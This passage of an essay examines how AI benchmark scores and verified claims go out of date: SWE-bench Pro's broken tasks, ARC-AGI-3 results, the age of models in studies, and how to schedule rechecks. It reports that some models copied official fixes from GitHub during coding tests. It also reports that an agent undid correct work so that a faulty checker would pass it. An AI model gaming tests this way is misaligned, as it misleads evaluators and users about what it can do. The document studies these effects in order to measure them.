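In July, after the top public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI published its own audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then inspected each flagged project and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were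 broken and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A model can pass some broken tasks. The score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

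Models could also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the answer in training.

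### The maintainers' repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Together, these make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was in the grading set-up or the environment. Many of these repairs made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's.

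Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that audits had flagged. When they rewrote a task's instruction, another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix, had to write a solution from the new text alone. The maintainers kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the model has to list the applications on a Mac. The instruction was to keep names exactly as they were, but the hidden test required "Sample" where the file was called "Sample.app". No system had solved the original version, but all five systems the maintainers compared solved it once the instruction mentioned removing ".app".

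The maintainers also found that one leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Version 2 cuts off the network while the agent works and grades its patch in a fresh environment.

On the 642 tasks of version 2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and the weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%. The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models. Scores on a harder subset of 51 tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the maintainers chose those tasks partly because several families of models had failed them, which helps explain the lower scores.

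The tasks, instructions and grading all changed, so the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not reflect progress by the models alone. The new score could also reflect memorisation because, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, blocking the network stops a model from looking up a fix but not from remembering one. All the fixes are older than the models tested, so there are no newer tasks to compare them with.

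### Fresh tasks and private tasks

Dan and colleagues mention two benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep collecting recent bug reports so that their tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. The newest tasks may postdate a model's cutoff, but scores from different editions are hard to compare. If one model scores 60% on the March tasks and another scores 66% on the September tasks, the second model may be better or its tasks may be easier. Running both models on the same edition would show which is better, provided the first is still available. Keeping some tasks in every edition would also help, but those tasks would gradually become as likely as any others to appear in training data.

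Updating a benchmark's tasks also conflicts with repeatability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release so that later results are comparable. This protects results from changes in the environment but not from memorisation, which becomes more likely the longer the tasks stay the same. New tasks, however, have been checked less. Engineers needed hundreds of hours to repair SWE-bench Pro, and few teams could spend that long on every monthly edition.

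A lower score on a newer benchmark doesn't show how much contamination inflated scores on the older one. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap exists because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) acknowledges.

Some benchmarks keep their tasks private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle-like tests called ARC-AGI, reports top scores only on private and "semi-private" tasks to limit leaks and overfitting. Scores on the same tasks can still be compared, but outsiders cannot check the tasks for faults as they did with SWE-bench Pro. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by testing its puzzles on people. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the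 public, so none was impossible.

Companies' internal benchmarks are less informative. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE" test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other developers' models and did not describe how it had checked the tasks. The scores may show real progress between the two models, but they don't help a customer choose between OpenAI and a competitor.

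### New papers about old models

A sound benchmark result can also mislead because the model tested is no longer typical. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how long the newest model named in each had been available when the study came out. The median was 281 days, and the middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

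In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Only seven studies gave a precise identifier, such as a dated version. The others used labels such as "ChatGPT", which left some doubt about which system was tested. Only three studies clearly reran some or all of their tests on a successor, and one more added a newer model without presenting it as an update.

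These proportions describe only the 40 studies. Iacono chose them deliberately to cover many subjects and types of publication. He used an AI model to help find candidates, had no fixed search procedure, and coded the studies alone. All 40 happened to include an OpenAI model, perhaps partly because of how he searched. A random sample could give quite different numbers. For the scale of the problem, Iacono points to Gringras and Salahshoor's preregistered audit of more than 18,000 records, which also found that the tested models were often well behind the best available.

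Iacono distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, meaning how well the claim is still supported after models and the tools around them have changed. "This model is the best at handling refunds" may stop being true within weeks, when a competitor releases a better one, while "Customers are more likely to accept a refusal that comes with a reason" may hold through several generations of models, because it is mainly about customers. A study that uses a two-year-old model can therefore still be good evidence for the second kind of claim. Iacono's scheme for sorting claims is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts which ones will last.

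Iacono also recommends dated wording, for the same reason that "passed on 1 March" is safer than "works". He prefers "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" to "Large language models achieve 68%", which also covers models that nobody tested.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that AI cannot do something

Claims about what AI cannot do are especially likely to go out of date, because a single new system can refute them. On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of the environments, while the launch announcement put frontier AI's score at 0.26%. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* listed the best result as 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

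| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's results page. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The claim that AI could not do ARC-AGI-3 matched the evidence in March but was plainly false by September. A study of a model released on launch day would have come out on 31 December if it had taken Iacono's median of 281 days to appear.

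The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% therefore mixes an improvement in the model with a change in the set-up. With the same set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

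OpenAI had already objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard set-up understated GPT-5.6 Sol, and argued for using features that developers build for their own models. ARC Prize defended the standard set-up as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard set-up compares models under equal conditions and the adapted one comes closer to what a customer could get. ARC Prize now publishes both results. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons, and with the standard set-up GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum.

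The score itself also needs explaining. It depends on how many moves the model makes compared with a person, and inefficiency is costly. If a person needs 10 moves and the model takes 100, the model's score for that level is

(10/100)² = 1%.

A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved fewer than 1% of the levels. After the launch, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two changes that raised scores slightly. The human baseline for each level changed from the second-best player to the median player, and the maximum score per level rose from 100% to 115%. When Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also mentioned a change to the standard prompt. These changes probably explain little of a rise from below 1% to 70%, but they could matter when two scores are close.

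Some new models score poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. The claim "AI can do ARC-AGI-3" is therefore also too broad if it leads someone to expect a small, cheap model to succeed.

To last, a claim should name the model, the set-up and the date: "In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private tasks, with the standard set-up and maximum reasoning effort." It should also give the benchmark version and scoring rule, because either can change under the same name. For a low score, "scored 7.8%" is safer than "cannot do the task", since OpenAI got much better results from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings. The same applies to a safety finding that a model cannot do something dangerous, because a better set-up could show that it always could.

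## Working out which claims a change affects

When the shop upgrades its rounding library, it has to decide which old test results are still valid. Rerunning every check would settle this, but a company with thousands of verified claims can't do that after each edit, especially if some checks are agent evaluations that cost several dollars a run. It needs a way to find the claims a change could affect, so that it can recheck only those.

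The usual method has five steps.

1. While a check runs, record everything it reads, including functions, constants, data files, library versions and the check's own code.
2. Store a fingerprint of each item with the result.
3. After a change, compute the fingerprints again and compare them with the stored ones.
4. If they all match, reuse the old result.
5. If any differ, mark the result as stale and run the check again, recording a new list.

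The new list is necessary because a check can read different things each time it runs. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2018), in *Build Systems à la Carte*, give the example of a spreadsheet cell that shows the value of either A1 or A2, depending on the number in C1. While C1 contains 1, the result depends only on A1 and C1. If somebody changes C1 to 2, the result starts to depend on A2. The old list doesn't include A2, but it does include C1, so the comparison still catches the change. More generally, a check that involves no chance runs exactly as before until it reads something that has changed, so if nothing on the list has changed, it reads nothing new.

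### Where the method comes from

AI researchers worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s. A reasoning program may draw hundreds of conclusions from an assumption that later turns out to be wrong. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, proposed storing a justification with each belief so the program could update only the beliefs that relied on the assumption. Doyle later described such records more generally as a way to trace the consequences of a change.

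Justifications are especially useful when a claim rests on several others. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a system never carries out an invalid action. The system must recognise invalid actions, and its verdict must control what happens next, so the claim loses its support if the evidence for either goes out of date. Other claims have two independent grounds and can survive the loss of one. Goswami tried a simpler method that treated every supporting item as sufficient by itself, and it marked unsupported claims as supported in 135 of 267 generated problems. Goswami built many of the problems to contain such combinations, so the proportion can't be generalised to real software, but the errors do show that a plain list of "related evidence" is not enough.

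In software testing, this is called regression test selection. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) shows how to choose which tests to rerun after an edit. The method records which branches of the program each test takes, then selects the tests that reached a point where the old and new versions differ. In one example, a procedure that averages numbers has three tests: an empty file, the input −1 (which produces an error), and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer edits only the line that reports the error, only the test with −1 has to run again.

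Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method safe if it picks every existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version. They proved that their method is safe as long as everything except the code stays the same. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) mentions two popular tools for Java programs, Ekstazi and STARTS. Ekstazi records what a test uses while it runs, and STARTS works this out from the code without running it. Some newer tools use machine learning to predict which tests matter, but they are not safe in this sense because a prediction can be wrong.

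Build systems, which turn source code into finished programs, make the same decision for every file they produce. According to Mokhov and colleagues, Make, which is more than 40 years old, checks when each file was last modified. Newer systems such as Shake and Bazel compare fingerprints of the contents, which lets them stop early. If a programmer adds a comment to a source file, these systems recompile that file, find that the output is identical and do not rebuild anything that depends on it.

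*LaForge* (2021) describes a more recent build system that automates the first step by observing system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. This is more reliable than asking developers to list the files by hand.

### What matching fingerprints guarantee

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) sets out when it is safe to reuse an old result. The paper is about reviewers' complaints about code and the tools that decide whether a programmer has dealt with them. Let *W* be the checks run on one version of a program, and *F* the recorded list of things those checks depended on. Alenezi makes two assumptions.

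- The checks are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result.
- The list is complete, meaning that any version of the program that agrees with the tested one on every item in *F* gives the same results for *W*.

The proposition is that if a later version matches the tested one on every item in *F*, running *W* on it would give the same results and therefore the same verdict.

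This holds because matching fingerprints mean that the two versions agree on every item in *F*. Since the list is complete, the checks must give the same results. The verdict depends only on those results, so it is the same too.

Most of the work is in the assumption that the list is complete, and hidden inputs can easily make it false.

- **Time:** A test that uses a discount code passes in June and fails in July because the code has expired, although nobody has edited anything.
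- **Files and networks:** If the function reads exchange rates from a file, a tool that tracks only code will miss an edit to that file.
- **Randomness:** A test that draws random prices may pass today and fail tomorrow with identical code, so it isn't deterministic in the first place.
- **New names:** Suppose the function uses Python's built-in "round", and a colleague adds another function called "round" to the same file. Python will now use the colleague's version, even though the text of the conversion function is the same.

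Alenezi's tool handles the last case by also recording which names each file defines. For inputs the tool can't trace, such as the clock, Alenezi recommends tracking whole files or rerunning the check on every version.

The guarantee also doesn't make a weak check stronger. It covers only the result of running the same checks again, so a wrong function that passed before will pass again if nothing has changed.

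### One complaint, five versions

Alenezi's main example is a function called "parse_quantity", which should reject every quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3.

| Version | What changes | Is the problem fixed? | Rule based on changed lines | Test with −3 only | Tests with −3, 0 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reviewer comments | No | Open | Fails | Fail |
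| 1 | A programmer reformats the code | No | Resolved | Fails | Fail |
| 2 | The function rejects negative numbers but accepts 0 | No | Resolved | Passes | Fail |
| 3 | A helper function now rejects 0 as well | Yes | Resolved | Passes | Pass |
| 4 | Somebody edits the helper, and it accepts 0 again | No | Resolved | Passes | Fail |

The rule in the fourth column treats a complaint as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed, so the reformatting is enough to close it. The test with −3 is real evidence, but it can't detect that the function still accepts 0.

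The three tests in the last column give the right answer every time, but only if somebody runs them again on version 4. "parse_quantity" itself hasn't changed in that version, so a tool that watched only that function would keep the result from version 3. The list recorded for version 3 includes the helper, because the tests ran it. The helper's fingerprint no longer matches, so the tests run again and fail.

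### The REVAL experiment

Alenezi turned the method into a tool called REVAL and tested it on 441 complaints about small Python programs. A script generated the programs' histories, mixing complete and partial fixes, cosmetic edits and later changes that brought a problem back. This produced 1,284 versions to judge. Six or seven hidden tests for each type of problem determined whether the problem was still present, as it was in 631 of the versions. The methods that ran tests were each given three.

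| Method | Remaining problems wrongly marked as resolved | Returning problems found | Test runs per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on changed lines | 72.9% | 5% | 0 |
| Stop checking after the first success | 30% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Recheck every version | 11% | 80.4% | 8.7 |
| REVAL | 11% | 80.4% | 5.7 |

REVAL gave the same verdict as full rechecking in all 6,420 comparisons, with 34% fewer test runs. The proposition predicts the matching verdicts if the lists are complete, but agreement on one benchmark can't prove that the lists are always complete.

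Full rechecking made the same 11% of errors, so those errors came from weak tests rather than skipped ones. With one test per complaint, REVAL wrongly resolved 37% of the remaining problems. With five, it wrongly resolved 2.6% and found 97% of the returning problems. Once a team has a reasonable way to decide when to recheck, it probably gains more from writing better tests than from running the old ones more often.

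In the main experiment, REVAL's tests came from the same hidden set used to determine whether each problem was actually present, which made them unusually good. Alenezi therefore had one AI agent write three tests per problem from the review comment and the original code, and another write a new set to determine whether the problem was present. REVAL did about as well, wrongly marking 13% of the remaining problems as resolved and detecting 88.3% of those that returned. The old and new sets used to determine this gave different results for 92 of the 1,284 versions, partly because some review comments were ambiguous. One comment, for example, left it unclear whether a function may alter a list passed to it.

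The 72.9% is weak evidence about real review tools. Alenezi designed the rule to isolate one kind of mistake, and 194 of the 631 remaining problems followed a cosmetic edit, which the rule always gets wrong, so a different mix of edits would have produced a different figure.

REVAL also took 3.3 times as long as rechecking everything, despite running fewer tests. The tests took only about 44 millionths of a second each, and recording and comparing their dependencies added 1.27 milliseconds per complaint. Since REVAL avoided three test runs per complaint, it saves time only if a test takes longer than

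1.27 / 3 ≈ 0.42 milliseconds.

Most real test suites take far longer than this, and reviews take longer still. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, logged 36 successful reviews by AI models, which took a median of 737 seconds. Avoiding any one of these reviews would have made up for an extra minute spent on comparisons, but only four were long enough to make up for 15 minutes.

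### The same number without a valid approval

Liu and colleagues studied a research project that uses a program to extract a numerical limit from reports and calculations. When the team changed the program's rules, it had to decide whether the old results were still usable. Running the old and new versions on the same 312 records showed that reusing the old results would have been wrong for 11. In one of the 11, the limit was the same but came from a different source, so comparing only the numbers would have missed the change.

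A number can also stay correct when its approval goes out of date. Suppose a manager approves a limit under a policy that the team later replaces. Only the approval depends on the policy, so the new policy should make the approval stale but not the calculation.

This works only if the policy is on the list of dependencies. Liu and colleagues used 24 invented scenarios to compare Make with a method that checks the contents of every input and the chain of evidence behind each result. Make handled all four ordinary policy edits correctly when the policy was listed, but failed all four when it wasn't, because the edits then didn't trigger a recheck of the approval.

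Even with the policy listed, Make succeeded in only 18 of the 24 scenarios, while the method based on contents succeeded in all 24. In some of the failures, a file had new contents but kept its old modification time. The researchers chose the scenarios to provoke such failures, and developers can set up Make to compare contents as well, so the scores don't measure how often Make fails in practice.

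### Files, single values and claims that nobody can settle

Hsu and colleagues tested their memory system for coding agents on seven generated projects. Each had 96 small behaviours that an earlier session had checked against a reference program. A new version of the reference program then arrived without a change history. About 18 data definitions had new values, one behaviour had new logic, and three definitions were missing. The agent had to sort the 96 old claims about these behaviours into three groups.

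- **Unaffected:** nothing that the behaviour uses has changed.
- **Affected:** something it uses has changed, and the new content is available.
- **Unprovable:** something it uses has changed, but the new content is missing, so no check can settle the claim.

Tracking whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 claims, although only about 17 had lost their support. Many behaviours read different values from the same file, so one new value makes them all look suspect. The system by Hsu and colleagues fingerprints each value instead. A value can have different names in different parts of a program, so the system first traces each name back to its original definition.

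They compared this with two alternatives, using two Anthropic models. In one, the agent had prose notes recording that each behaviour had passed and where the session had checked it. In the other, the agent had no notes. An agent scores higher for flagging claims that have lost their support and lower for false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Median score with fingerprints | With prose notes | With no notes |
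|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The smaller model, Haiku, did better with fingerprints in all seven projects, whichever alternative they are compared with. If the kind of record made no difference, one side would win all seven with probability

2 × (½)⁷ ≈ 0.016,

so chance is an unlikely explanation. Prose notes were no better than nothing for Haiku, probably because they recorded where somebody had looked but not what the content was at the time.

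The result for Sonnet is inconclusive. Fingerprints tied with prose notes in three projects and did better in the other four. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all four untied projects with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Sonnet often worked out the old values without help by comparing the new reference with the project's own data, so it had little room to improve. The experiment therefore can't show whether fingerprints would help a strong model on harder projects. The projects were unusually easy to analyse, and each condition ran only once per project.

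A correct list doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well. One Haiku session received the right list but rejected most of it after further reasoning, and flagged only 22% of the claims that had lost their support. Another correctly flagged all 17 claims, then rewrote the data file so badly that the project went from passing 520 of 576 hidden tests to passing none.

The agent can label a claim "unprovable" when information is missing, instead of having to guess whether the claim still holds. The agent didn't make up the missing content in any of the 42 sessions, though in two it filled the gap with an empty value. But the label was available in every session, so the experiment doesn't show whether it prevented guessing.

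The same system also stores the strength of evidence separately from its freshness. With a single confidence score, a rigorous proof about an old version of the function and a rough guess about the current one might both get 0.5, even though the proof needs to be repeated for the current version and the guess needs to be replaced with a better check. Separate records also prevent the common mistake of treating a weak result as strong because it is recent, since rerunning a poor test makes its evidence fresher but no stronger.

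When an answer relies on several facts, the system gives it the strength of the weakest one. It also treats a language model's suggestion as unproven until an observation or a deterministic program confirms it. The experiment didn't test these rules, because all its evidence was of the strongest kind.

### When the requirement changes

Rechecking helps only if the check still tests the right thing. Rothermel and Harrold call a test obsolete if the new specification no longer allows its input or requires a different output, and their method assumes that somebody has already removed such tests. If the government changed the rounding rule, the shop's tests would become obsolete but would still pass when rerun.

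A new requirement can also leave the old tests valid but insufficient. Goswami describes a version of the video game Pong with a new rule that the ball's horizontal speed must be at least half its total speed. The ratio was 0.481, so the game broke the rule, but all 21 existing tests still passed. They remained good evidence for the old requirements, but the new one needed its own test.

Requirements can change even when the instruction stays the same. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task in an online office service. The researchers then changed the agent's starting data but kept the instruction and the checking program.

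One instruction was to assign garden plot B3 to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status, which was "Active" when Pro wrote the check and "Dormant" in the changed data. One of Pro's programs had stored the word "Active", so it rejected agents that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted an incorrect change to "Active". Another compared the final status with the initial one and was right both times.

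Each model wrote 96 programs. After the change, 82 of Flash's programs and 79 of Pro's judged every case correctly. The change broke 7 of the 89 Flash programs that had been fully correct on the original data, and 5 of Pro's 83. It therefore caused half of Flash's 14 failures but only 5 of Pro's 17. The other failing programs had been faulty from the start. Writing new programs for the changed data produced 82 correct ones for Flash and 86 for Pro, so starting again isn't reliable either.

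A bad check can also lead an agent to undo correct work, much as outdated failure reports did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. In one case, the agent had correctly assigned two issues to the current team, but the check rejected the assignments. The agent then moved the issues to the old team, which the check accepted.

Ning and colleagues looked for this effect in 44 pairings of an agent's work with a checking program, each with two starting points. Where the program had made no errors on the changed data, the agent delivered correct work from both starting points in 32 of 33 pairings. Where it had made errors, this happened in only 1 of 11. Many of the failures were correct results that the program blocked. An unreliable check can therefore be worse than no check. When the agents continued from partly finished work, they made 42 correct deliveries out of 44 if they were just asked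 to finish the task and preserve what they had done, compared with 33 when a program decided.

### Tracking too much or too little

The REVAL experiment also compared three levels of detail in the list of dependencies.

| What the tool tracks | Test runs per complaint | Problems from a changed constant wrongly marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 7.60 | 17% |
| Functions only | 5.67 | 100% |
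| Functions, constants and defined names | 5.73 | 17% |

Tracking only functions missed every problem that came back because someone changed a constant, such as a maximum quantity stored outside the function. Also tracking constants and names caught most of these problems, with about 1% more test runs. Tracking whole files gave the same verdicts but needed a third more test runs than the most complete of the finer lists. After edits unrelated to the complaint, the whole-file method reran the tests 58.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for REVAL.

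An unnecessary recheck wastes a known amount of time or money, but a missing dependency gives no warning, because the claim stays marked as good. So it makes sense to start by listing whole files as dependencies, and to use finer lists only where rechecking takes a lot of time or money. For a test that takes a fraction of a second, the extra precision may never be worth the effort. For a review that takes 12 minutes, avoiding 71 false alarms among 96 claims would save about 14 hours.

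A more detailed list of what a claim depends on needs more care. Hsu and colleagues suggest building the list twice, independently, once from the source code and once from a record of what the checking session consulted, then investigating any item that appears in only one version. In their experiment, an agent that compared lists this way found a shared helper function that no earlier session had recorded. Neither version would include a hosted model that changes without notice, so claims that depend on one also need scheduled rechecks.

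## Deciding how often to recheck

A provider can change the language model behind the shop's refund decisions without notice, so the shop has to test the model on a schedule. Testing every hour would cost too much, and testing once a year could leave customers with wrong decisions for months.

### The best interval

Suppose that changes which undermine the claim happen at random moments, but at a constant average rate of *r* per day. With *r* = 0.02, that means one every 50 days on average. The claim is sound just after a successful check, and the probability that nothing has undermined it *t* days later is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. If the shop checks every *T* days, averaging this probability over the interval gives the expected share of time for which the claim is sound:

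(1 − *e*⁻ʳᵀ) / (*rT*).

At *r* = 0.02, this is 93% with weekly checks and 75% with checks every 30 days. The formula assumes that a check always detects the problem and that somebody fixes it immediately.

Now let each check cost *c*, and let each day of relying on an undermined claim cost *L*. The average cost per day is

*c*/*T* + *L* × [1 − (1 − *e*⁻ʳᵀ) / (*rT*)].

If *rT* is small, the part in square brackets is approximately *rT*/2. The chance of a change during the interval is then about *rT*, and on average the change comes halfway through. The cost per day becomes

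*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*rL*)).

If a test of the refund model costs 40 euros and a day of bad decisions costs 100, the approximate best interval between tests is √(80/2) = √40, or about 6.3 days. The exact solution is 6.6 days, which would save the shop about one cent a day.

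The shop needs only a rough estimate of *r*. Checking twice as often as necessary raises the total cost by about 27%, and checking half as often as necessary raises it by about 20%. The best checking frequency varies with the square root of *r*, so the estimate would have to be off by a factor of four to make the shop check twice or half as often as it should.

The short formula fails when checks are expensive. If a test costs 4,000 euros, the formula gives an interval of 63 days, but the best interval is about 150. Above 5,000 euros, regular checks are never worth the money, because a check gains at most 50 sound days on average, and each day is worth 100 euros. The shop would then need a cheaper test or a way to do without the claim.

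Some losses are hard to express in euros, for instance when a model is used to protect children. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that an organisation should act only while its confidence in the evidence exceeds a threshold, set in advance and higher where safety is at stake. It does not specify how to measure confidence. If the shop used the probability *e*⁻ʳᵗ and a threshold of 95%, it would have to recheck every 2.6 days. If it rechecks every 6.3 days, the probability falls to 88% just before each check.

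That also means about 88% of the checks find nothing wrong. Search engines have a similar problem, since they keep copies of web pages and have to revisit each page to see whether it has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) mentions an estimate that up to 53% of these visits fetch an unchanged page. Such a visit still has some value if somebody relies on the page, because it renews the evidence that the copy is current.

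### Several claims and too few checks

When the shop can't check every claim as often as it would like, concentrating on the ones that change fastest can be a mistake. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, showed this using the same constant-rate model to study how a search engine should divide a fixed number of visits among web pages.

Suppose one claim changes nine times a day on average and another changes once a day, and the shop can make only one check a day. If it checks the slower claim, that claim is sound for

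(1 − *e*⁻¹) / 1 ≈ 0.63

of the time. If it checks the faster one instead, the share is

(1 − *e*⁻⁹) / 9 ≈ 0.11.

A successful check of the faster claim stays good for less than three hours on average, so it is usually out of date long before the next day's check. If the two claims matter equally, the shop should use its daily check on the slower one.

With ten checks a day, the shop can cover both. Nine checks for the faster claim and one for the slower keep the two sound for an average of 63% of the time. Five each gives 69%, and seven and three gives 71%. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that equal treatment always beats allocating checks in proportion to the rate of change, however the rates vary. The best allocation is different again, as in their example of five pages and five visits a day:

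| Changes per day | Best visits per day to keep the most pages current | Best visits per day to keep pages from being out of date for long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.09 |

To keep the most pages current, the search engine should ignore the page that changes fastest. That is acceptable only if nobody relies on the old copy, so a verified claim treated this way would have to be marked "unknown". The last column measures how long each copy has been out of date, which is a better guide when errors do more damage the longer they last. By that measure, the search engine should ignore no page and visit the faster-changing ones slightly more often.

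The result can also reverse when errors in one claim do more harm than errors in the other. If the shop must use its single daily check on one of the two claims, it should choose the faster-changing one when an hour of error there does more than 0.63/0.11, or about 5.7, times as much harm as an hour of error in the other. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* includes such differences in its schedule through an "embarrassment" measure, which counts how often a user clicks on a search result and finds that the page no longer fits the query. An outdated page that nobody visits causes no embarrassment, so it can wait. Similarly, the shop should test its rule for everyday refunds more often than a rule it applies twice a year, even if both change equally often.

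### Is the rate really constant?

If claims fail at a constant rate, one that has survived for a year is no more likely to fail tomorrow than one checked yesterday. To test this on web pages, Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the pattern expected from a constant rate. But with daily visits they couldn't distinguish one change from several on the same day, and four months was too short to learn much about pages that rarely change.

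Medicine has data over a longer period. A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a question, and new studies can overturn its conclusion. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, looking for signals that a review needed updating, such as new evidence of harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect. Half the reviews lasted 5.5 years or longer without a signal (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years), but 15% had one within a year and 23% within two.

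Seven of the reviews already had a signal on the day they came out. New signals appeared for 8 of the other 93 reviews in the first year and 8 of the remaining 85 in the second. These rates, 8.6% and 9.4%, are almost the same, as the model predicts. But with so few cases, the true rates could be between about 4% and 16% in the first year and 5% and 17% in the second. A rate that doubled or halved could easily have produced the same counts.

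An expiry date should count from the day of the check, because the result of a test run in March is already three months old when a report on it is published in June. The delay can be longer. At least three of the seven reviews that were out of date when published must have taken more than a year to get from the end of their search for studies to publication, because only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year of the search ending (11% had one within two years).

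Reviews on heart and circulatory disease needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Because the formula uses a square root, that would justify rechecking them about 1.6 times as often if each check takes the same work and the stakes are equal. Shojania and colleagues judged the need for an update without experts in each subject, so a signal that a review needs updating is a reason to look again and doesn't prove that the review was wrong.

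### Replaying what agents observed

Coding agents leave records that allow a similar test. They often run a short command to find something out, such as which options an installed tool accepts. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, calls these commands probes. He randomly sampled 400 from about eight months of his own agents' work, reran them, and compared the new answers with the old ones.

Only 109 of the replays were informative. Most of the rest failed because of how they were run, for instance when the protected test environment blocked the command or lacked a password. The original answer still held in 78 of the 109 (72%). In the other 31, somebody had upgraded a tool, a data file had grown or changed, or the code under examination was different.

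Monperrus found no decline with age and concluded that such knowledge changes for specific reasons, not by gradual decay. But sudden upgrades are compatible with a constant rate of change if they come at random times. Under a constant rate, fewer of the older answers should still hold. The last column below gives the shares expected if all the answers had the same constant rate, chosen to match the total of 78. It assumes typical ages of 15, 60 and 150 days for the three groups.

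| Age of the answer | Still held | 95% confidence interval | Expected with one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 8 of 12 (67%) | 39% to 86% | 95% |
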